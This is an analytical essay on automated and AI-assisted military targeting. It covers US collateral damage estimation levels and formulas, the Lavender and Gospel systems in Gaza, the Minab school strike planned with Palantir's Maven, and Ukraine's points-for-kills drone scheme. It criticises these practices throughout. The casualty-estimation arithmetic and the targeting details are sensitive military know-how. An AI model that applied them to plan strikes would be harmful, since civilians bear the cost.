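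Brehm disagrees and treats law enforcement rules as the default, even along a border between states that are technically still at war. She gives weight to whether the state controls the situation well enough to make an arrest. Her reading fits the factual test for an armed conflict better, since there has been no sustained fighting in Korea for decades. But an invasion could change which rules apply within minutes, and the gun's sensors cannot detect that legal change. She therefore wants people to stay involved closely enough to notice it and adapt.

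The choice of law matters most for soldiers. A farmer who walks into a zone is a civilian in both war and peace, and a warning sign does not change that. Even in wartime, the law does not always permit automatic fire at anyone who crosses a line. Brehm cites the ICRC's commentary on the treatment of prisoners of war, which says guards may not open fire automatically when a prisoner crosses the "death line" around a camp.

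### From borders to crowds

Manufacturers also sell these guns to guard sites away from front lines, where few trespassers are soldiers. The Super aEgis II reportedly guards airbases and a royal palace in the United Arab Emirates, and airports, power plants and pipelines elsewhere.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons would be incompatible with the right to peaceful assembly, because machines would have difficulty telling peaceful protesters from violent ones. Engineers cannot anticipate every situation in a crowd, and software may misread a tone of voice or a facial expression. People may also act differently in front of a machine, which may then mistake their fear for a threat. The prospect of facing such weapons could also deter people from protesting.

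Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against these systems, predicts that software will probably never read people as well as an officer does. That is hard to prove, and police officers misread crowds too. But its argument holds without the prediction, because one person throwing a stone does not make the people beside him violent. A profile based on presence in a crowd would therefore be wrong even if the sensors worked perfectly.

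Israel already uses remotely operated guns for policing. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) reported that residents of the Al-Aroub refugee camp said the turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas. "We don't open the window, we don't open the door," a shopkeeper said. The turrets are not autonomous, and gas is usually less deadly than bullets, but it spreads to people who have done nothing, including those who stay at home. Brehm argues that weapons marketed as non-lethal need the same individual human control as guns, because their effects depend on who is exposed and how.

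Newer guns are easier to move. Israel's defence ministry has bought the SMASH Hopper, a remotely controlled gun station from the Israeli company Smart Shooter that weighs about 15 kilograms and fits on light vehicles and robots as well as fixed posts. The Jerusalem Post reports that it scans for and detects targets automatically, and that its uses include border security, "remote ambush" and operations in cities. Defence Blog's *Israel buys more Smart Shooter’s AI-guided weapon station* says the image-processing software helps an operator detect, track and engage targets, so this too is a gun with decision-support software. An army can fence and signpost the ground in front of a tower, but people near a moving gun may have no way of knowing where its zone begins.

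## Numerical limits on civilian deaths: US practice and Gaza

Air-defence batteries and border guns cannot estimate how many bystanders a shot will hurt, so their owners rely on an empty sky or a closed zone. An air force bombing a town has neither, and its planners must therefore predict the harm from each strike. American planners use collateral damage estimation, a standard procedure that calculates the expected number of civilian casualties from weapon data and population figures. If that number exceeds the casualty cut-off value, the strike needs approval from a higher authority.

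Software can help with the arithmetic, but it is decision support because people decide whether to attack. Lavender and the Gospel, Israeli programs that suggest people and buildings to attack in Gaza, are also decision support. These cases matter for autonomous weapons because a numerical limit is one of the few parts of a proportionality assessment that a programmer could copy directly into software.

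### Five levels of estimation

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an instruction to all US forces, sets out the procedure in detail. Before an attack, planners must establish what the target is and whether civilians or protected objects lie within range of the weapon's effects. If so, they look for another weapon or method that would spare them. If none would, they estimate how many civilians the strike will injure or kill, then ask whether that harm is excessive and whether a more senior commander must decide.

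Analysts work through up to five levels, each of which uses more data and further restricts the choice of weapon. They can usually stop once a level gives a "low" result.

| Level | What the analyst considers | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target's identity, boundary and use, and everything civilian within one large radius that covers nearly every conventional US weapon | Nearly any conventional weapon |
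| 2 | A smaller radius for guided weapons; for unguided ones, whether the target is big enough to hit reliably | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | The radius for a particular warhead and fuze | That warhead and fuze, or a guided warhead with a smaller radius |
| 4 | How nearby buildings are constructed, and the direction from which the weapon arrives | Usually a warhead that explodes underground or inside the target |
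| 5 | How many people are in the affected buildings and open spaces | A strike within the cut-off value |

At Level 1, analysts draw the radius around the target on imagery that is normally no more than 90 days old. They then look for homes, schools, hospitals and anything on the no-strike list, a register of protected places.

A "low" result still allows some risk to civilians. For the first three levels, weapons specialists set the radius so that a person standing in the open beyond it has less than a 10% chance of serious or fatal wounds. If 20 people stood just outside it, the analyst would record no concern, although the strike might be expected to seriously wound or kill almost two of them. The specialists round each radius up, so the real risk is probably lower. Level 4 uses a different threshold, less than 1% structural damage to neighbouring buildings, and assumes civilians are indoors.

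### From floor space to casualties

Analysts reach Level 5 when no change of weapon or tactics can keep civilians outside the danger radius. They also have to complete it for every dual-use target, such as a factory that supplies both an army and the public. For each affected building they calculate:

expected casualties = affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000 × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

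The population densities come from a table for the country or region, with separate figures for day, night and special events. The casualty factor is the share of occupants whom analysts expect the strike to hurt. For an ordinary building, it is 1.0 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the danger radius and 0.25 if the building only touches the outer half.

Suppose a three-storey block of flats measures 50 by 40 feet and half of it lies within the radius. The affected floor area is 3,000 square feet. The densities below are invented, and the totals are rounded up, as in the instruction.

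| Time of strike | Assumed people per 1,000 square feet | Casualties at factor 1.0 | Casualties at factor 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Night | 6 | 18 | 5 |

With a cut-off value of 10, only the night strike with the higher factor would need senior approval. Moving the aimpoint a few metres could take the building out of the inner half and cut the estimate from 18 to 5. The instruction encourages planners to move the aimpoint where they can, and doing so may well save lives, but the real danger doesn't fall by nearly three-quarters over those few metres.

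A joint technical group of the armed services produces the danger radii, and regional commands maintain the population tables. The Defense Secretary and the President control the cut-off value through the rules of engagement for each operation.

The Joint Chiefs warn against presenting the estimate as an expected "casualty count". The estimate leaves out passing cars and pedestrians whose presence nobody can predict, and it assumes that every weapon works as designed. A figure from a density table would also be too low for a house where displaced relatives are staying, unless an analyst has and uses better intelligence.

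The formula does not correct a mistake in identifying the target. According to the 2009 instruction, recent reports from operations showed that misidentified targets caused most incidents of collateral damage. The next public edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), reworded the question about identity because identification was not mainly the job of the person estimating the damage. This division of labour is sensible, but it means analysts can calculate an acceptable number of civilian deaths for a strike on the wrong house.

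### Thirty in Iraq, ten against Islamic State

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the cut-off was 30 expected civilian deaths, according to Crawford (2016), who cites US documents released by WikiLeaks. Marc Garlasco, a former defence intelligence analyst, said that for a strike on Saddam Hussein, an estimate of up to 29 civilian deaths was "not a problem", but at 30 planners needed approval from President Bush or Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. His interview is quoted in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up to 29 civilians to take out Saddam Hussein*. The same article cites the journalist Andrew Cockburn, who reported that officials almost always approved such requests for high-value targets.

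The numbers were lower in the air war against Islamic State. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported that commanders could accept up to 10 civilian casualties in several areas. The limits varied with the time, the place and the value of the target, and the riskiest missions went to the White House. In BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, a former official said that the casualty limit determined which level of commander had to approve a strike. BuzzFeed News also reported that there was no clear-cut way to choose the limit and that staff often relied on subjective judgement.

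In 2018 the Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights until that year, regretted the change. She argued that without such a number, commanders have no "forcing mechanism" to make them discuss, before a campaign starts, what civilian harm they would accept. The Pentagon replied that its estimation process was rigorous and that it regularly updated the method using analysis of past strikes.

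A military can remove a term from its doctrine and keep the practice, because the rules for a particular operation can still reserve riskier strikes for senior officers. Outsiders cannot easily check whether this happens, because Central Command has been using a later, classified edition of the instruction, according to another Defense Daily article.

### Lavender: a suspicion score for people

US planners start from a target and estimate who else would be hurt, but in Gaza the choice of targets is itself disputed. After Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank, as someone it could kill at home, according to *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Its sources said the army had previously bombed only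 senior commanders in their homes and had not routinely tracked junior members, so it did not know who they were.

Lavender was meant to find suspected militants. According to +972 Magazine, engineers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled those members. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants.

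The IDF denied that any such kill list existed. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. According to a broader denial in The Washington Times (2024), the IDF used no artificial intelligence that identified terrorists or tried to predict whether a person was one.

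That broader denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of an Israeli military intelligence centre for data science and AI. In footage obtained by +972 Magazine, he described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and chose a threshold, but people made the final decisions. He may have been describing an earlier system, since he said the army first used it in 2021, but the lecture still shows that the army was scoring people in this way before the war.

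The evidence for what happened during the war is thinner. The magazine relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, whose accounts Fortune (2024) could not verify. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), judged that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautioned that nobody could fully test the reports without access to the systems.

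### Who counted as an operative

If the officers' account is right, the people who assembled the training data helped decide whom the army would treat as a combatant. One source who worked with the data science team said the examples of Hamas operatives included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force, so many people on its payroll did civilian work. A model trained on these examples would learn to identify others with similar phone contacts, including people with no connection to Hamas.

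Some features also have innocent explanations. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, recommends building a machine of this kind. It suggests raising a person's score for sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or for often changing phone or address. The book does not name Lavender, so Lavender may not use these features. In a war, though, civilians also change phones and addresses often, because they flee, lose phones and lend them to one another. The army may also trace an old phone to its new owner.

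Officers determined how many people were marked by choosing the score threshold. One senior officer, identified only as B., said they lowered it on days when they ran short of targets. At times the lower threshold included police and civil defence workers who, in his words, "don't really endanger soldiers". Such people are generally civilians under the law.

### Twenty seconds

+972 Magazine reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had correctly identified 90% as affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's results without examining the underlying intelligence. A source identified as B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. He could then approve the strike, subject to a collateral damage check.

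The IDF replied that an analyst must always examine a target independently and verify that it is lawful. Both statements could be true, since officers under pressure may ignore a written requirement. Time-stamped records would show how long each approval took.

At 20 seconds each, a single officer could have checked all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would have caught women the system had marked by mistake, but not men. By their own account, the officers were close to what Blanchard and Bruun call passive approvers, although Lavender remained a decision-support system because a person had to authorise each bombing.

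B. also defended the method. He said that everyone in his unit had lost somebody on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a fair argument for consistent scoring but a weak one for this use of it, because people still chose the threshold and, by his own account, lowered it when superiors shouted for more targets.

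### What a 10% error rate means

If the sampled error rate held for the whole list, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had no affiliation with Hamas. If the sample was 300 names, the true rate could plausibly be between about 6.6% and 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

The 10% figure is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, so it doesn't mislead in the way a per-flight accuracy figure could mislead a Patriot crew. The same mistakes look rare when measured against a population of about 2.3 million, where 3,700 mistakes amount to roughly one unaffiliated person in 600. Lavender could have classified more than 99.8% of unaffiliated people correctly and still marked thousands of them. If a lower threshold had doubled that rate of mistakes, it would have added another 3,700.

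The calculation does not measure how many people died by mistake, because the two figures do not show how many of the 37,000 marked people the air force attacked. The IDF disputes that the names were approved targets.

The rate also does not apply to every day of the war, because the army checked the sample once and then changed the threshold. Lowering the threshold would probably have raised the error rate, since people with lower scores resemble known militants less. The staff who checked the sample may also have relied on much of the same intelligence as the software, so they could have made the same mistakes.

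The figure also measures affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing. If the checkers counted ministry clerks as correct results, the share of people whom the army could not lawfully attack was higher than 10%. Even when the name was correct, the army could still find the wrong man if a son or brother was carrying the phone.

### The Gospel

The Gospel, or *Habsora* in Hebrew, suggests buildings rather than people as targets. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* summarises an earlier +972 report that the system generates targets "almost automatically". A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory".

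The IDF said in its response to the Guardian that it attacks only military targets and operatives and follows the rules of proportionality and precaution. Opinio Juris notes that the army has publicly mentioned producing targets on a large scale and does not appear to deny using digital technology to do so.

A combatant remains a lawful target when he goes home, but a block of flats usually becomes one only through military use, which can end. A room where militants met last month may now house a family. The faster a system produces building targets, the harder it is for staff to recheck each one before a strike.

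### The order of 7 October

Kingsley (2024) reported for The New York Times, in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, that Israel's military leadership issued an order at 1 p.m. on the day of the Hamas attack. The order took effect immediately and let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. According to Nukta's summary of the findings, the order also let the army bomb ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when they were alone outside.

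The +972 sources had given a similar figure eight months earlier. Two of them said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative whom Lavender marked. Previously, they said, it had accepted none when it targeted low-ranking militants. They also said the army had several times authorised killing more than 100 civilians to target a battalion or brigade commander.

The limit of 20 rests on firmer evidence than Lavender's list. The Times reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who helped select and vet targets, and Ynet says they reviewed dozens of military documents. Some of their sources may also have spoken to +972. But the IDF also responded differently to the Times, acknowledging that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October while insisting that its methods remained lawful. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement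 after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll* reported that the IDF added that Hamas embeds itself among civilians.

Both investigations criticised the estimates that officers compared with the limit. The New York Times described a "crude statistical model" of civilian risk, and +972 said that automated software miscounted the people in each household. Using a statistical model is not itself a fault, since the American method also uses averages. But an army can correct a bad model only by comparing its predictions with what happened, and The Times reported that the IDF routinely failed to review civilian harm after strikes.

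Recorded deaths are consistent with a high limit. Airwars, a London-based group that monitors civilian harm, documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The count doesn't show how many deaths the officers had expected or how many of the dead were fighters.

US and Israeli sources gave different reasons for striking at night. The US officials quoted by Military Times said their forces often did so because buildings were less likely to be occupied. The +972 sources said the Israeli army usually bombed at night because the men it was targeting were at home then, though their families were there too.

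### Does the number replace the weighing?

The law of proportionality sets no numerical limit on civilian deaths. It requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage for each attack. Critics object that a single limit for a whole class of targets replaces this weighing, because the advantage varies while the permitted deaths stay the same. Defenders answer that the limit only determines who must decide, and that an officer considering a strike below it must still weigh the harm against the advantage.

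The US instruction mostly supports the defenders. It defines the cut-off value as a threshold for referring a target to a higher authority, and separately tells planners to ask whether the harm would be excessive. The Joint Chiefs also state that the procedure neither adds to nor reduces a commander's legal duties. The French armed forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE, 2014) similarly describes estimation as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework".

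Critics can also point to the instruction's one-page quick guide, which ends with a yes-or-no box for whether the estimate is within the cut-off value but has no box for whether the harm is excessive. Analysts must label any strike within the limit "low", so with a limit of 30, the label would cover a strike expected to hurt 29 civilians. A busy officer could easily take that label as an answer to the legal question of whether the harm is excessive.

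Garlasco's phrase "not a problem" suggests that some people accepted death tolls below the limit without weighing them against the target's value, although he was talking about Saddam Hussein. Killing 29 civilians might have been justified for a target of his value, but would be much harder to justify for one of his guards. If senior officials also approve nearly every request above the limit, as Cockburn reported for high-value targets, referral delays strikes but does little to restrain them.

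A cut-off value therefore works as the defenders describe when officers regularly refuse strikes below it and their superiors regularly refuse strikes above it. It becomes an allowance when officers check only that the estimated civilian deaths do not exceed it. Investigators could distinguish the two using records of refused strikes and the reasons officers gave for approving others.

A single allowance for a whole class of targets, such as 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter, could satisfy the law only if the maximum harm were proportionate even for the least important target in the class. That would be difficult to defend if the +972 account is accurate. One of its sources called junior fighters "garbage targets", and others said the army used unguided bombs on them because precise ones were too expensive to waste. If the IDF is right that its officers assessed every strike properly,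 20 was only the most they could authorize.

Israel's defenders can also argue that killing a fighter brought a greater military advantage after 7 October than in an earlier, smaller conflict. Just Security noted that Israeli officials had said anonymously that the army was now hitting targets it would not previously have considered worth the risk to civilians. A larger war can raise the value of a strike, for instance if killing a man stops an attack he is preparing. But under the law, only the advantage that the attack itself offers counts, so the importance of winning the war does not make every junior fighter a more valuable target.

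Misidentification weakens the case further. If the marked man is not a fighter, killing him brings no military advantage, so no number of civilian deaths could be proportionate. An officer who knows that one name in ten is wrong cannot tell which ones are. The duty of precaution doesn't require certainty, but a longer review of a man's file would often have been feasible when the strike was planned for the hour he came home.

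A limit on civilian deaths per strike also does not limit the total. At 15 civilians per target, a list of 37,000 targets would permit 555,000 civilian deaths, nearly a quarter of Gaza's population. The permitted total therefore depends as much on the length of the list as on the limit per target. Nobody has reported a plan to kill that many people, and the actual toll was far lower. When analysts could investigate only a few dozen commanders, their slow work restricted the number of strikes, whatever the limit was.

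Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* calls on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until international rules exist. Moyes and Albane Guyot argue that in practice these systems have led to more attacks with little human evaluation. A halt would restore some of the old limit on the number of attacks, but it would not have changed the order of 7 October, which was written by people and applied to targets from any source.

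## The Minab school strike: how a database decides what is military

A collateral damage estimate assumes that planners have identified the target correctly. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, American forces fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab while classes were under way. Their target records listed the building as part of a naval base.

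People selected and approved the target of the strike, and officers supplied the coordinates. They had prepared the attack with the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from the American company Palantir. The strike did not involve an autonomous weapon system, but it matters here because such systems could rely on the same kind of record.

### The attack and the death toll

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the strike between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., with 170 to 264 pupils present. After the first missile hit, the principal reportedly moved the children into a prayer room and phoned their parents to come and collect them. The second missile hit that room. Just Security counts three missiles, while officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation count two.

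Estimates of the dead range from about 150 to 182. The highest comes from Iranian state media, which reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed (Aydogan, 2026). Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The most detailed count comes from Minab's prosecutor, who gave a final toll of 156 in April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child (DeCamp, 2026). Amnesty International also gives 156, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

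The United States has not confirmed any figure. In March an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that every count came from the Iranian government. Human Rights Watch partially checked lists of the dead by matching some names with details on body bags and caskets. The prosecutor's later, lower count is probably the best available, because a government trying to exaggerate the toll would have had little reason to publish it.

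### From naval building to school

In 2013 the building stood inside a compound of the naval branch of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base, and workers had removed watchtowers and opened three public entrances. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground, according to a September investigation by Bloomberg, which the Los Angeles Times carried as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school also had a website.

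The IRGC still used the neighbouring buildings, which were lawful targets. The journalist who spoke to Fox News said the school served the children of IRGC sailors and accused Iran of using the children as shields. Amnesty, which called the strike unlawful, also said Iran should move civilians away from military sites where feasible. But a school for sailors' children is still a civilian object, and its location beside a base gave planners more reason to check where the base ended.

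### Why the old label survived

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the database from which planners develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the database's core, MIDB, as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The DIA's record still listed the school as part of the base, and officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, used that record to create the strike coordinates.

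In 2019, an analyst who had noticed the change logged remarks about the site in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the target database, so the remarks never reached the people choosing targets. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

Old imagery explains only part of this. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, when the soccer pitch and painted walls were already there. If the report is right, even the old images probably showed a school, and the failure was that nobody compared them with the label.

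In July CNN reported, in an article carried by KEYT, that senior commanders had bypassed alerts in critical databases warning that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". One source told CNN, as Aydogan relayed, "It was obviously old info." The alerts concerned the age of the records, and no source has said that any of them identified the building as a school.

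Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, which left fixed sites largely unverified. That order makes sense for finding missile launchers, which can be driven away, but it can miss changes in how a building is used.

American doctrine also offers an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip this on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Centcom carried it out. The officials who described the Pentagon's investigation to Bloomberg said the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack had left less time to finalise targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Unlike a Patriot crew with a minute to respond to an incoming missile, the attacker at Minab chose when to strike, and the building had stood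 in the same place for years.

### What Maven did and did not do

Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data, such as satellite imagery and intelligence reports, in one program for planning and coordinating operations. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes that Maven can suggest possible targets, help staff choose munitions, and summarise documents using language models such as Anthropic's Claude.

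According to Bloomberg, the Minab site went into Maven with its old classification, alongside other potential targets, and was among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take staff hours, but Maven reduced much of that work to minutes.

Maven passed on the false label without a warning, although some Centcom personnel had expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent information. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. Maven did not create the label, and no published evidence shows that it misclassified a picture of a school as a naval building. It also did not launch the strike, and lawyers, commanders and launch crews normally act after Maven's part in the process.

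The later reviews offered less protection than one would expect from their number. As Just Security points out, a lawyer who works from the DIA's classification cannot discover that it is wrong. The two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile in 2003 had a similar problem.

### Were people or software at fault?

Critics blamed AI within days of the strike. Albergotti rejected this in an article of 18 March, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. These sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photographs for the target list. A week earlier, The Washington Post had also reported a probable intelligence error in the list, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

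In Bloomberg's September account, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation agreed that the intelligence was outdated, but added that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven.

These accounts mostly fit together. Albergotti's sources explain how the error entered the target list, and the investigators explain why nobody caught it. Overreliance on software is also a human failing. The main disagreement is over whether the software contributed at all. The investigators deserve more weight on this point because they had seen more of the evidence, but their account is anonymous and nobody outside the government can compare it with the report.

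Albergotti also argues that AI would probably have avoided this mistake, because software can compare old and new satellite images, and a simple internet search would have found the school. This is plausible, but only if someone tells the software to check. He says reviewers would normally request the image comparison after noticing something odd. People who trusted the label had little reason to look for anything odd.

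Palantir told Bloomberg that nothing showed its software was to blame, and that it was not responsible for the accuracy of the data in Maven or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies." Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but added that military users' understanding of a tool often comes to differ from what the contract provides. Palantir's answer may settle who was responsible under the contract, but not whether users had been told clearly enough what Maven did not check.

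After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some. Such a check could therefore be built within months, though it is not known whether it would have flagged the Minab record or whether anyone had asked for it earlier.

### The label as the definition of a target

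A building's legal status can change with its use, but a database entry reflects a judgement made when it was written. Whoever first listed the Minab building as part of a naval base was probably right. The entry became wrong when the building became a school, but planners still used it to define a legitimate target. As long as nobody at Centcom checked the entry, the school could be attacked without anyone there deciding that attacking a school was permissible.

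The false entry also weakened the other protections. A no-strike list protects a school only if someone has listed it as a school. The legal presumption of civilian status applies only in cases of doubt, and an official record can prevent that doubt. Just Security adds that an officer who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility might have expected little civilian harm, so the strike could have appeared proportionate.

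Outdated records can lead to mistaken strikes even without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. Faster software lets a force act on more old records before anyone rechecks them. If, for illustration, 1% of the records for fixed sites were wrong, a list of 100 targets for the first day would contain one mistake on average, and a list of 1,000 would contain ten.

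An autonomous weapon given the Minab record would have started with the same error. A camera might not have helped if the weapon only compared the building with a stored picture of its shape. It might well have found a match, because the building was the same one, with a different use. A weapon programmed to attack only naval equipment might have found none and held its fire, but its target profile would then have depended on what its sensors detected that morning instead of on the old label. A human supervisor might have seen children in the yard if the weapon had sent back clear pictures in time.

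### The missing civilian-harm review

The Pentagon expanded its civilian-harm staff after a drone strike based on a misidentification killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. These teams map the civilians around a target and develop ways to attack it with less risk to them. ProPublica, as summarised by Straight Arrow News, reported that the administration had eliminated around 90% of the mission, which once had about 200 people. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cuts. Centcom's team fell from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign.

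The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. They attributed this to the cuts and to a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine.

This is good evidence that the cuts helped remove a check, but weaker evidence that they caused the strike. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the site. The entry had remained wrong while the teams were at full strength, although that proves little if they never had reason to examine it. But their job was to look for civilians near targets, and this school was visible in commercial imagery. At half an hour per target, one person would need more than 12 working weeks to check 1,000 targets, while ten people would need just over one.

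### The UN findings and the unpublished report

In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026) writes in *UN Report* that the mission rejected the possibility that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident. That finding fits the American explanation of a false record, since planners who believed the record would have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school.

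The mission also found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence", Bloomberg reported. Just Security had earlier argued from the preliminary US inquiry that the strike probably broke the duty to verify targets, but that an error based on old data fell well short of the intent required for the war crime of deliberately attacking civilian objects. It considered dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge. CNN later reported that warnings about old data were bypassed, which strengthens the case that commanders took a known risk, though such warnings are less specific than a warning about a school.

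The mission's report is not binding. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that a White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

The Pentagon had not published its own findings by mid-October 2026. When Hegseth announced the formal investigation in March, he promised, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. Bloomberg's October article, which The Straits Times ran as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until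 after the 3 November elections at the earliest, but the timing was not final.

The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. The House deadline is weak because the 30 days start only when the report is complete, and the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still under way.

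## Ukraine: points for kills and drones that finish the attack alone

A target list identifies what planners may attack, but not which targets to prioritize. Ukraine's government uses points to set those priorities. Since August 2024, it has awarded drone units points for each Russian soldier they kill and each vehicle they destroy, and the units exchange the points for more drones.

Pilots fly most of these drones by remote control, so the points guide human decisions. But an automatic targeting system would need a similar table of values, and a growing number of Ukrainian drones can finish an attack without their pilot.

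### The price list

Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, proposed the scheme, called Army of Drones Bonus or ePoints, in 2023. Shuster's *How Ukraine Gamified Drone Warfare* (2025) reports that senior officers rejected the idea until President Zelensky ordered them to adopt it. Fedorov set the point values in consultation with the military. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025) adds that the cabinet agrees on the values, and *Уп'ятеро більше мотивації*, from the Ukrainian outlet Focus, reports that the latest change amended a cabinet resolution. Politicians therefore approve the ranking of targets, which commanders and suppliers decide for most weapons.

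To claim points, a unit uploads footage to DELTA, the military's system for sharing battlefield information. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game, with points and prizes* (2026), for example one from the attacking drone and one from a surveillance drone. Analysts in Kyiv then decide whether the unit hit the target or destroyed it, as the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes. A board of experts and officers tallies the results each month.

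Units spend their points on Brave1 Market, a government website that sells drones, ground robots and jamming equipment. A basic attack drone costs 1.3 points and a Vampire, a heavy six-rotor bomber, costs 43, according to the Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026), a legal analysis by a US Army colonel. By August 2026, more than 400 units had received equipment this way and orders had reached $1 billion, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*.

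The full table is now classified, but officials and soldiers have disclosed many of its values.

| Result | Reported points |
|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 2 at first, later 6, then 12 |
| Soldier wounded | 8 |
| Drone operator killed | 25 |
| Drone operator wounded | 15 |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Tank damaged | 20 |
| Rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 or 70, depending on the account |

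Accounts disagree on some of these point values and dates. *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (2025) puts the rise to 12 points in May 2025, but the BBC was still reporting six that July. *Drone Bonus Program*, from the government's Digital State UA, gives September, which is more likely. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put a tank at eight points, but most accounts say 40.

If a tank stayed at 40 points, its value fell from 20 dead soldiers to just over three. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs the government agency behind the scheme, told The Washington Post that the shift came about because Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front and was sending small groups of infantry instead. Prisoners score highly because Ukraine can exchange them for its own. The most recent change gives short-range air defence units five times as many points for a jet-powered attack drone as for a propeller-driven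 one.

### Did units follow the points?

Fedorov told Shuster that after he raised the reward for killing a soldier in early 2025, "the kill count doubled in a month." Officials reported that drone units killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024. By April 2026 the monthly figure exceeded 35,200.

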